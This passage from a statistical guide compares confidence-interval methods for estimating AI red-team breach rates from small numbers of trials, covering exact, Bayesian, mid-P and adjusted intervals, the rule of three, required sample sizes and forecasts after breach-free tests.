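Sterne's method sometimes produces a set with a gap. For no breaches in 20 trials at 90% confidence, Schilling and Doi report a set that runs from 0% to 12.7% and then from 14.1% to 14.7%. They found gaps in about 40% of the 300 combinations of sample size and confidence level they checked. Blyth and Still in 1983 and Casella in 1986 developed methods that avoid the gaps, and Casella identified all the methods that have the smallest possible average width while keeping the guarantee. From this group, Schilling and Doi picked the one with the highest coverage and called it Length/Coverage Optimal (LCO). With 12 trials at 90% confidence and a true rate near 18.4%, the better-known Blyth-Still-Casella interval, also from this group, misses the true rate nearly twice as often as LCO.

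For 20 trials, the 95% LCO intervals are 0% to 16.7% after no breaches, 0.26% to 24.4% after one and 4.2% to 37.2% after three. The lower limit after one breach is twice the Clopper-Pearson value and matches the repaired Wilson limit, which also puts the whole 5% error allowance at the lower end. The upper limits are close to the Clopper-Pearson ones, and after two breaches the LCO limit is higher, at 32.0% rather than 31.7%. At low breach rates, these intervals are therefore more useful for showing that a defense fails too often than for showing that a system is safe.

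These methods also have some odd properties:

- **Higher confidence can exclude more.** After 6 breaches in 20 trials, the LCO lower limit is 14.1% at 90% confidence and 14.7% at 93.85%. The interval with more confidence therefore leaves out rates that the other one includes. Blaker proved in 2000 that every method with the smallest possible average width has this problem for some results.
- **A failed attack can make a system look worse.** In 0.89% of the comparisons that Schilling and Doi made, one more trial without a breach raised the LCO upper limit. The largest reversal they found in either limit was 1.3 percentage points.
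- **The guarantee covers only the pair of limits.** At a true rate just above 24.4%, 2.8% of samples of 20 trials give an LCO upper limit that is too low. Each Clopper-Pearson limit, by contrast, is wrong in at most 2.5% of samples.

Blaker's method avoids the first problem, and its intervals always lie inside the Clopper-Pearson intervals. Schilling and Doi found that its average width was at most 0.62% above the minimum for up to 100 trials. But Thulin notes that, like Sterne's method, it sometimes produces an interval in separate pieces. He considers these defects serious enough to prefer Clopper-Pearson. Schilling and Doi consider them secondary because they do not concern the particular experiment being analyzed. Schilling and Doi also found the conflict between confidence levels in only 2 of 10,300 LCO comparisons at the usual 90%, 95% and 99% levels. Their view seems reasonable for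 a single report at 95% confidence, but a red team that adds trials every week will have more trouble explaining why a successful defense raised the upper limit.

### Is the guarantee worth its cost?

Agresti and Coull described a choice between an interval with at least 95% coverage, which typically delivers 98% or 99%, and a narrower one whose coverage sometimes falls below 95% but is usually close to it. They preferred the narrower one for most applications. Brown and colleagues called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless someone demands guaranteed coverage. Even then, they added, better exact methods exist. Their case depends on several premises, and the published comments challenge most of them.

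One premise is that a confidence level describes average coverage. Casella instead wanted a 95% interval to always have at least 95% coverage. He saw no practical reason to accept less, because a computer can find the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage by brute force. In his example with 100 trials, the Blyth-Still interval always kept at least 95% coverage, and its coverage varied much less than that of the Agresti-Coull interval, an approximation to Wilson's.

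Another premise is that too much coverage is as bad as too little. Corcoran and Mehta found this premise implicit in Brown and colleagues' comparison of the methods, and called it their fundamental disagreement with them. Schilling and Doi later sided with Corcoran and Mehta, describing coverage above the stated level as a bonus and proposing to measure only the shortfall. Both arguments are persuasive about coverage itself, since an interval that is right more often than promised harms nobody by being right. The harm comes from the extra width, as the audit example shows.

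Corcoran and Mehta compared the widths of intervals for 25 trials. They set two methods that guarantee coverage, the Blyth-Still-Casella interval and one based on an exact likelihood ratio test, against the approximate methods. Both guaranteed intervals were shorter on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate was below 10% or above 90%. The Jeffreys interval was always shorter than both, but by at most 2.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues replied that the guaranteed intervals could be about 8% longer than Jeffreys and 10% longer than Wilson, which they did not consider negligible.

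The result at low rates does not hold for every method and sample size, so it is a weaker argument for red teams to use the guaranteed methods than it first appears. With 20 trials and a true rate of 5%, the calculated average width is 23.3 points for LCO, still 1.4 points more than for Wilson.

Brown and colleagues conceded in their reply that their other premise, that most models are only approximate, applies less well to the binomial model, because in some settings we can be confident that it holds very precisely. Thulin makes the same point in favor of exact methods. The interval's guarantee holds only if a red team's trials meet the binomial assumptions, so a team whose attackers adapt as they go gets a wider interval without the guaranteed coverage.

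Santner computed intervals for 50 trials that guaranteed the stated coverage at every true rate, then lowered the guaranteed level to 93.5% so that average coverage was about 95%. The result compared well with the intervals that Brown and colleagues recommended, but they rejected it because it was more complicated and needed a special program. The original calculation took less than two seconds on Santner's 400 MHz computer, so speed was not an obstacle.

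Schilling and Doi did the same with LCO, and their results suggest that the two camps were closer than they seemed. With 20 trials and an average coverage of 95%, the adjusted intervals had an average width of 31.9 points and a minimum coverage of 92.9%, compared with 32.5 points and 83.7% for the Wilson interval. So even someone who cares mainly about average coverage can avoid the deep drop in Wilson coverage at low rates, if they are willing to use special software.

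### When a safety claim needs the guarantee

Schilling and Doi suggest that a person who computes a single interval might prefer guaranteed coverage, while an agency that computes many can rely on average coverage. A company about to release one system is like the person, and a regulator who reads hundreds of reports is like the agency. Thulin notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals, which removes the choice.

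Still, in a single small test, the Clopper-Pearson guarantee adds less to a safety claim than Wilson's worst coverage suggests. That shortfall in coverage comes from Wilson's lower limit, and a safety claim depends on the upper limit. When the true rate is just above Wilson's upper limit for 0, 1 or 3 breaches in 20, the calculated chance that Wilson's upper limit is too low is 3.0%, 3.3% or 3.6%, respectively. Clopper-Pearson keeps this chance at or below 2.5%, but its upper limit after one breach is 24.9% instead of 23.6%, a difference that few release decisions should depend on.

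If only the upper limit matters, the team can give it the whole 5% error allowance. Solving P(X ≤ 1) = 5% for 20 trials gives a one-sided upper limit of 21.6%, with guaranteed 95% coverage. This is lower than the upper end of either two-sided interval, but the team must decide to report a one-sided limit before it sees the results.

The guarantee matters much more when a claim combines many limits. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a privacy audit, which tests whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. The audit computes 2K Clopper-Pearson upper limits over a grid of K thresholds chosen using separate runs. Each limit is allowed a ξ/(2K) chance of error, where ξ is the chance allowed for the whole audit. The chance that at least one limit is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most ξ. This argument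 requires each limit's chance of error to be at most ξ/(2K) at the true rate it bounds, which good average coverage over all rates does not ensure.

A red team faces the same problem if it tests ten types of attack and wants 95% confidence that all ten true breach rates lie below their upper limits. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally leaves 0.5% for each limit. For an attack type with 1 breach in 20 trials, this raises the Clopper-Pearson upper limit from 21.6% to 31.7%.

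## Bayesian, mid-P and adjusted intervals

Several alternatives to the Wald interval besides Wilson and Clopper-Pearson rest on quite different reasoning but give similar ranges for most breach counts. The ranges differ most when the sample contains zero or one breach.

### Credible intervals

A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. Many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way, but its 95% refers to how often intervals computed from repeated samples would contain the true rate. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior distribution, and the credible interval contains 95% of the posterior.

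The calculation is short if the prior is a beta distribution. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the probability of k breaches in n trials is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is

Beta(k + a, n − k + b)

The prior therefore works like a extra breaches and b extra non-breaches.

The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. After 1 breach in 20 trials, the posterior is Beta(2, 20). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end gives an equal-tailed interval from 1.2% to 23.8%.

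The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 1/2, puts extra weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It gives rates below 10% a probability of 20.5%, compared with 10% under the uniform prior. It has this shape because it is uniform in the arcsine of √p, a scale on which chance variation is about equally large at every true rate. After 1 breach in 20, the posterior is Beta(1.5, 19.5), and the interval runs from 0.5% to 21.1%.

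The choice of prior matters with only 20 trials. If no attack succeeds, the uniform prior gives a 10.9% probability that the true rate is above 10%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 3.9%. Brown and colleagues call the Jeffreys prior noninformative, and Bowyer and colleagues use the same word for the uniform prior. A red team that reports a credible interval should therefore name its prior.

A developer could also choose a prior concentrated on low rates, perhaps because earlier versions of the system held up well. Bowyer and colleagues warn that such priors narrow the interval but can introduce bias, because reliable information for choosing them is usually unavailable. Part of the low upper limit in a safety claim would then come from the developer's expectations.

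The Bayesian construction does not guarantee 95% coverage. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) makes this point and adds that coverage can still be good in practice. Coverage can be calculated as for any other interval. A published interval's label may not show whether it is Bayesian. For example, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents a software package for small AI evaluations that labels its intervals "confidence intervals" even when the method is Bayesian.

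### The mid-P interval

The mid-P interval changes the Clopper-Pearson tests by counting only half the probability of the observed result. Its limits solve

lower limit: P(X > k) + ½P(X = k) = 2.5%

upper limit: P(X < k) + ½P(X = k) = 2.5%

The Clopper-Pearson tests use P(X ≥ k) and P(X ≤ k). Both include the probability of the observed count, k, so they sum to more than 100%. Including only half of that probability in each makes them sum to exactly 100%, as they would for a continuous measurement.

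After no breaches in 20 trials, the mid-P upper limit solves ½(1 − p)^20 = 2.5%, which gives 13.9%, compared with 16.8% for Clopper-Pearson. After one breach in 20, the mid-P interval runs from 0.25% to 22.3%.

The mid-P interval gives up the coverage guarantee, but Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, found that it meets a weaker condition at all the usual confidence levels, while the Wilson interval does not. The condition requires, for each limit separately, that average coverage between one jump in coverage and the next be at least the confidence level.

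Garthwaite and colleagues also constructed the interval with the smallest average length that meets their condition. They start with an upper limit of 100% for n breaches and work down one count at a time, choosing each limit so that average coverage between it and the limit above equals the nominal level. The mid-P interval is only a little longer. Their condition is much stricter than good average coverage over all rates, because a surplus at one rate can't offset a shortfall at a distant one. It still doesn't protect a developer whose system has a breach rate where coverage is low between two jumps.

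The Jeffreys interval approximates the mid-P interval, although its derivation is Bayesian. The upper limits of three intervals are 97.5% quantiles of these distributions:

- Clopper-Pearson for k − 1 breaches: Beta(k, n − k + 1)
- Jeffreys for k breaches: Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½)
- Clopper-Pearson for k breaches: Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The mid-P equation averages the two Clopper-Pearson probabilities, P(X ≤ k − 1) and P(X ≤ k), so its solution lies between the two Clopper-Pearson limits. The Jeffreys distribution has parameters halfway between those of the two Clopper-Pearson distributions and gives a similar limit. Brown and colleagues write the mid-P limit as the average of the two Clopper-Pearson limits, but averaging the probabilities and then solving for p gives a different result. For 1 breach in 20, the average of the limits is 20.9%, while the mid-P equation gives 22.3%.

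The same list shows why the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval. Raising the first parameter of a beta distribution and lowering the second moves every quantile up. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit uses a larger first parameter and a smaller second parameter than the Jeffreys limit, so it is higher. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit uses Beta(k, n − k + 1), where both differences are reversed, so it is lower than the Jeffreys limit.

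### The Agresti-Coull interval

Agresti and Coull wanted an interval that beginners could calculate by hand. They took the center of the Wilson interval, which adds about two breaches and two non-breaches to the counts, and applied the Wald formula to the result. With p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), the interval is

p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²))

For 1 breach in 20 trials, the Agresti-Coull interval is centered at p̃ = 12.3% and runs from −0.9% to 25.4%. Agresti and Coull (2001), in *[Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion]: Comment*, explain why it is wider than the Wilson interval. The Wilson width uses a weighted average of the variances at k/n and at one half, while the Agresti-Coull width uses the variance at the weighted average of those two rates, and that variance is larger.

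The table gives the 95% intervals for 20 trials. Brown and colleagues published the Jeffreys limits, and the others are calculated.

| Breaches in 20 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys | Mid-P | Agresti-Coull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% to 16.1% | 0% to 11.7% | 0% to 13.9% | −2.9% to 19.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0.25% to 22.3% | −0.9% to 25.4% |
| 3 | 5.4% to 36.3% | 4.4% to 34.9% | 4.0% to 35.6% | 4.4% to 36.9% |

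After three breaches, the upper limits differ by only 2 percentage points. After no breaches, they range from 11.7% to 19.0%, and the Agresti-Coull limit is higher than the Clopper-Pearson limit of 16.8%. The Agresti-Coull interval is meant to avoid the excess width of Clopper-Pearson, but it is wider for the results that a well-defended system usually produces.

### Behavior near zero

With the uniform prior, the equal-tailed interval excludes zero even when no attack succeeded, because it always removes 2.5% of the posterior from the lower end. With 20 trials and no successes, the lower limit is 0.12%, and every other count gives a higher one. If the true rate is below 0.12%, no result gives an interval that contains it, so coverage is zero.

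The remedy is to start the interval at zero when there are no breaches. Brown and colleagues do this for the Jeffreys interval, whose equal-tailed version has a smaller form of the same defect, with a lower limit of about 0.002%. Another option is the highest-density interval, which contains the most probable rates. With a uniform prior and no breaches, it runs from 0% to 13.3%. Brown and colleagues do not recommend highest-density intervals in general, because these are harder to compute and the Jeffreys version has worse coverage than the equal-tailed one.

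The Jeffreys interval's upper limit can also be too low. After no breaches, the limit is only 11.7% because the prior already favored rates near zero. If the true rate is just above 11.7%, a team has an 8.4% chance of seeing no breach and reporting an upper limit below the true rate, compared with the intended 2.5%. More trials barely reduce this error. In large samples, its chance is still 8.1% when the true rate is about 2.5/n.

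Brown and colleagues considered the Jeffreys upper limit too small after a test with no breaches and replaced it with the Clopper-Pearson limit, the solution of (1 − p)^n = 2.5%. For 20 trials this raises the limit from 11.7% to 16.8%. They also set the lower limit after one breach to zero. In their reply to comments on the paper, they admitted that they saw no fundamental motivation for this correction, unlike the Poisson repair of the Wilson interval. Still, a red team that reports the unmodified Jeffreys limit after a test with no breaches claims more safety than the data support.

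The next table compares the methods' calculated results for 20 trials. The last column gives the chance of seeing no breaches when the true rate is just above the method's upper limit for zero breaches.

| Interval | Lowest coverage for true rates below 10% | Upper limit after no breaches | Chance that this limit is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, equal-tailed | 0% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Jeffreys | 89.6% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
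| Modified Jeffreys | 93.3% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Mid-P | 95.1% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Agresti-Coull | 94.2% | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Wilson | 83.7% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.5% | 16.8% | 2.5% |

The mid-P interval provably does well at low rates. At its lower limit for k breaches, P(X > k) plus half of P(X = k) equals 2.5%, so the probability of k or more breaches is at most 5%. The lower limit is therefore too high at most 5% of the time. With 20 trials, the upper limit is never below 13.9%, so it can't be too low when the true rate is below 13.9%, and coverage is at least 95% at every such rate. Just above 13.9%, samples with no breaches occur 5% of the time and give an upper limit that is too low, so coverage drops to 93.5%.

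The Agresti-Coull interval also keeps its coverage high when the true breach rate is near zero, because its lower limit after one breach is negative and so excludes no low rates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) prefers it for this high coverage and because it is intuitive, and reports that its coverage never fell below 92.5%. Agresti and Coull found coverage below 90% with 5 trials, so that minimum does not hold for every sample size. The 2026 paper also reports a lowest Wilson coverage of 89%, at 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. It evidently missed the deeper drop to about 84%, which occurs at true rates closer to 0% and 100%.

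### Ranking by coverage and length

Brown and colleagues compared the average coverage of the Wald, Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals over all true rates. Agresti-Coull had the highest average, slightly above 95%. Wilson and Jeffreys were both very close to 95%, with Jeffreys perhaps a little closer, and Wald was far below.

Jeffreys intervals were slightly shorter than Wilson intervals, but not by enough to matter in practice. For up to about 20 trials, Agresti-Coull intervals were on average 2 to 4 percentage points longer than Jeffreys intervals, and the gap faded beyond about 30 trials.

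Which interval is shortest depends on the true rate. With 25 trials, Wilson was the shortest of the four for rates between 21% and 79%, and Jeffreys was the shortest between 13.3% and 21%. Below 13.3% the Wald interval was shortest, but its coverage there is too poor for it to be used. At a true rate of 5% with 20 trials, the calculated average width is 19.2 percentage points for Jeffreys and 21.9 for Wilson. Most of this difference comes from the Jeffreys upper limit of 11.7% when there are no breaches. Raising that limit to 16.8% increases the average Jeffreys width to 21.3 points.

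Agresti and Coull objected that a fair comparison of lengths should use the modified Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, since Brown and colleagues recommended the modifications. They checked and conceded that both were still shorter than their own interval, though by less than the unmodified versions. The only exception was below 10 trials, where the modified Jeffreys interval was longer.

From these results, Brown and colleagues recommended either Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials. For more than 40 they recommended Agresti-Coull, because by then the three intervals are similar and it has the simplest formula. A simple formula matters little to a red team with a computer. In their reply to the comments, Brown and colleagues said they preferred Wilson if the need for simplicity could be relaxed "even a little". Agresti and Coull also preferred Wilson for statistical practice and kept their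 own interval for teaching.

The mid-P interval was not among the recommended three, but it has strong supporters. Agresti and Coull described exact tests with the mid-P adjustment as a "nearly gold standard" for binomial and other discrete data. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009), a review of studies comparing intervals, describes Robert Newcombe as also favoring the mid-P method, along with Wilson's.

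Another argument for Jeffreys and mid-P applies when a reader will use only one of the two limits. Malay Ghosh, commenting on Brown and colleagues, pointed out that the Jeffreys prior makes each limit's chance of error approach the intended value especially quickly as samples grow. Brown and colleagues agreed, believed that mid-P shares this property, and noted that Wilson lacks it. They suggested that it might be worth requiring where people use the limits separately. A release decision based on an upper limit is such a case. But the argument concerns large samples and rates away from zero, and the 8.4% error after a clean test shows that it can fail badly elsewhere.

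### A simulation with independent questions

Bowyer and colleagues tested several of these methods for evaluations of language models. In their simplest simulation, the questions in each dataset were independent and shared one true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment five times with new random numbers barely changed the results.

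They compared the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals with a credible interval from the uniform prior and with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed results, here 10,000 times, calculates the breach rate in each, and uses the range of the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. If the observed results contain no breaches, every new sample also has none, so the interval has zero width.

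Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the confidence level at small sample sizes. The Wald and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below that level, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, based on separate simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

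The simulation is a fair test of the Wilson interval's average performance, but the Bayesian interval was almost certain to do well because the true rates came from its uniform prior. When true rates come from the prior, a 95% credible interval by definition contains the true rate in 95% of datasets on average, whatever the sample size. Uniform true rates are also a poor match for red-teaming, where breach rates are often near zero.

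Bowyer and colleagues tested a mismatched prior in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from three other distributions, centered near 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as sample size grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 datasets each, and found much the same result. Because the method treats successes and failures alike, the result for 95% also applies to a breach rate of 5%.

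None of these cases is very close to zero. In the distribution centered near 17%, about 95% of the rates lie between 10% and 24%. At lower rates, the mismatch can instead make coverage too low. The uniform prior adds a breach to the count, so after one real breach in 20 trials the lower limit is 1.2%. If the true rate is 1%, only teams that see no breaches get an interval that contains it, so coverage is 81.8%.

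The code Bowyer and colleagues print for a single model uses the equal-tailed interval, so it also excludes zero after a clean test. If true breach rates were spread evenly between 0% and 1%, this interval's calculated average coverage with 20 trials would be 78.7%. Starting the interval at zero after a clean test would raise this to 90.6%. The Jeffreys interval with the same adjustment would average 96.6%, but its upper limit after a clean test would still be too low.

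## No breaches observed: upper limits, sample sizes and forecasts

When a red-team test finds no breaches, the lower confidence limit is zero under any sensible method, so only the upper limit matters. Its formula is simple enough to work out by hand.

### The rule of three

If the true breach rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass without a breach is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

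(1 − p)^n = 0.05

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 trials the limit is 13.9%. This is the Clopper-Pearson limit with the whole 5% error allowance at the upper end.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact formula, so it is conservative.

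Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote for doctors, and their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and a vaccine trial without major side effects.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Eypasch concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

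He also warned that a higher limit from a smaller series does not mean that the operation is more dangerous. Likewise, if one red-teamed system has no breaches in 20 trials and another has none in 300, their upper limits are 13.9% and 1.0%, but the difference reflects only the amount of testing.

Eypasch calls the limit the "maximum risk", which is too strong because the true rate can exceed it. A system with a true breach rate of 20% will show no breaches in 20 trials 1.2% of the time.

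### One-sided and two-sided limits

A two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end, so after no breaches the limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Since ln(0.025) is −3.689, the limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The table gives upper limits after a test with no breaches, with the two-sided Wilson interval for comparison.

| Trials | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% limit | Clopper-Pearson two-sided upper limit | Wilson two-sided upper limit |
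|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.00% | 25.89% | 30.85% | 27.75% |
| 20 | 15.00% | 13.91% | 16.84% | 16.11% |
| 50 | 6.00% | 5.82% | 7.11% | 7.13% |
| 100 | 3.00% | 2.95% | 3.62% | 3.70% |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.99% | 1.22% | 1.26% |

Two teams could therefore run the same 100 trials, see no breaches and report upper limits of 3.0% and 3.6%, both labeled "95%". A report should state which kind of limit it gives.

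GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, notes that the usual "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence in this case. Using the 3/n limit when there are no breaches and the ordinary two-sided interval otherwise lowers the coverage. Suppose a team does this with 20 trials and the true rate is just above 13.9%. It sees no breaches 5% of the time and reports an upper limit that is too low. Another 1.5% of the time it sees seven or more breaches and reports a lower limit that is too high, so coverage is 93.5%. A team that wants to use a one-sided limit must therefore commit to it before the test.

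A one-sided upper limit deserves the name "exact" more than the two-sided interval does. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* (Scholz, 2007) calls one-sided limits "exact" because their minimum coverage equals the confidence level. With 20 trials, the 95% upper limit is never below 13.9%, so its coverage is 100% at every true rate below 13.9% and drops to 95% just above it.

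### When Wilson's limit is higher than Clopper-Pearson's

When a test finds no breaches, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit is higher than Wilson's for up to 45 trials and lower for 46 or more.

When no breaches are observed, Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), or 3.84/(n + 3.84) at 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson limit has a different form, but 3.69/(n + 1.84) approximates it closely. Wilson's limit is lower in small samples because its denominator adds more to n. As n grows, these additions matter less, and Wilson's limit becomes the higher of the two because its numerator is larger.

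The numerators differ because Wilson's test approximates the probability of no breaches with the tail of a normal curve. In a large sample with a low breach rate and λ = np expected breaches, a count of zero lies about √λ standard deviations below the mean. Wilson's test rejects a rate when √λ exceeds 1.96, or equivalently when λ exceeds 3.84. The actual probability of no breaches, e^(−λ), falls to 2.5% at λ = 3.69, so Wilson's limit is slightly too cautious.

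The difference is too small to affect a release decision. With no breaches in 300 trials, the upper limit is 1.26% for Wilson and 1.22% for Clopper-Pearson. In large samples, Wilson's limit is also slightly higher after one, two or three breaches. A team that observes no breaches in 46 or more trials and publishes the upper limit of a two-sided Wilson interval makes a sound safety claim.

### Where a one-sided Wilson limit misleads

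The same substitution is also a problem when a team uses Wilson's formula for a one-sided 95% limit. Here z is 1.645 and z² is 2.71, so the limit after no breaches is 2.71/(n + 2.71), which is below the exact limit at every sample size. With 100 trials, Wilson's formula gives 2.63% and the exact formula gives 2.95%.

Wilson's upper limit after no breaches in 100 trials is 2.63%. If the true rate is just above that, a team has a 6.9% chance of seeing no breaches and reporting a limit that is too low. Coverage there is 93.1%, the lowest for any low breach rate at this sample size. After no breaches in 20 trials, Wilson's limit is 11.9%, and coverage can fall to 92.1%.

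When a large sample contains no breaches, Wilson's upper limit is too low as a one-sided 95% limit and too high as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. As the expected number of breaches λ rises, the probability of observing none falls as e^(−λ), while the normal tail falls more slowly, roughly as e^(−λ/2). The actual probability starts above the normal tail and ends below it. The two are equal at a one-sided confidence level of about 96.9%, which is above the one-sided limit's 95% but below the 97.5% that applies to the upper end of the two-sided interval.

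Statisticians have studied one-sided limits separately because a single limit has no opposite limit whose error could offset its own. Brown and colleagues note that most of the coverage error in a two-sided interval arises because counts are whole numbers, while in a one-sided interval the error from skewness can be larger. They cite Hall's 1982 analysis of the problem.

Hall's correction moves both Wald limits toward one half by

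(z²/3 + 1/6) × (1 − 2k/n)/n

After 1 breach in 20 trials, this correction raises the one-sided 95% upper limit by 4.8 percentage points. Cai extended the correction in 2005. Thulin describes the result as a coverage-corrected version of the one-sided Wald limit and reports that Cai recommended it for general use.

Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten one-sided methods with 30 trials. They plotted lower limits, but a lower limit at a true rate of 95% behaves like an upper limit at 5%. Cai's limit and Kott-Liu, their own modification of Hall's limit, had coverage close to 95% almost everywhere. Hall's limit had large drops in coverage near both ends of the range, and Cai's fell to 88% at one point with a true rate near 100%.

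That low point corresponds to an upper limit after a test with no breaches. The published formulas give the following results for 0 breaches in 20 trials. The last column is the chance of seeing no breaches when the true rate is just above the limit.

| One-sided 95% method | Upper limit after 0 in 20 | Chance that this limit is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| Cai | 9.7% | 13.1% |
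| Kott-Liu | 10.7% | 10.4% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 13.9% | 5.0% |

The corrected methods do worse than Wilson here, although they do better over most of the range. They adjust a smooth curve for skewness, but at low breach rates much of the probability is concentrated at a count of zero. A team that observes no breaches has no reason to use any of these approximations, because the exact formula is shorter than most of them.

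### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's true breach rate is below 1%. If the test allows no breaches, the number of trials n must satisfy 0.99^n ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 299, and the rule of three gives 300.

A developer who used the one-sided 95% Wilson limit would need only 268 trials without a breach to claim a breach rate below 1%. But a system with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time, which is more than the 5% error rate implied by 95% confidence.

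The developer can also allow for some breaches and run more trials. With one breach allowed, the probability of at most one breach at a true rate of 1% must be no more than 5%:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

This requires 473 trials. The table gives the calculated sample sizes for other rates and allowances.

| Claimed maximum breach rate | No breach allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
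|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The number of trials required grows in proportion to 1/p, so claiming an upper limit one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. Twenty trials without a breach are too few even to claim that the breach rate is below 10%.

Allowing no breaches requires the fewest trials, but a good system can easily fail the test. A system with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the claimed maximum, passes the 299-trial test only 55% of the time. It passes the 473-trial test with one breach allowed 76% of the time, and the 628-trial test with two allowed 87% of the time. A system with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests.

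### Why the allowance must come first

A developer might plan 299 trials, see one breach and then extend the test to 473 trials, since one breach in 473 also supports the claim. The final result looks the same as if the developer had planned 473 from the start, but the chance of a false claim is higher.

At a true breach rate of 1%, the system passes the first stage (no breaches in 299 trials) 4.95% of the time. It has exactly one breach in those trials 15.0% of the time, and in 17.4% of those cases it has none in the next 174. Passing this way adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of 7.6%. If the developer is also willing to extend the test to 628 trials and allow two breaches, the total reaches 9.3%.

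Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing such a system, and the developer has given the system several chances to pass. To keep the total chance at 5%, the developer must choose the number of trials and the allowance together before the first attack.

If the team fixes the number of trials at 473 and reports the upper limit for however many breaches it finds, the limit is valid without any allowance, because the results don't affect the number of trials. The exact one-sided limit is 0.63% after no breaches, just under 1% after one and about 1.3% after two, so the developer can't claim a rate below 1% if there are two breaches.

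### Forecasting the next trials

An upper limit on p does not predict whether the next attacks will succeed, which is often what people reading about a test with no breaches want to know. After no breaches in 20 trials, the exact one-sided limit allows any rate from 0% to 13.9%. The next 20 trials can't produce a breach if the rate is 0%, but they have a 95% chance of producing at least one if it is 13.9%. The limit gives no reason to favor any rate in between.

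A forecast needs some way to weight the possible rates, and a prior distribution provides one. With a uniform prior, the answer follows from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century while considering the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After k breaches in n trials, the probability that the next trial is a breach is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the mean of the posterior distribution, Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). After no breaches in 20, it equals 1/22, or 4.5%, so the next trial is clean with probability 21/22. If it is clean, there are now 21 clean trials, and the one after that is clean with probability 22/23. The probability that the next 20 trials are all clean is the product

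21/22 × 22/23 × … × 40/41 = 21/41

Almost everything cancels. The result is 51.2%, which leaves a 48.8% chance of at least one breach.

Under a uniform prior on the breach rate, the chance of at least one breach in the next m trials after n clean ones is m/(n + m + 1). After a clean test of 20 or 300 trials, a second test of the same length therefore has about an even chance of finding a breach.

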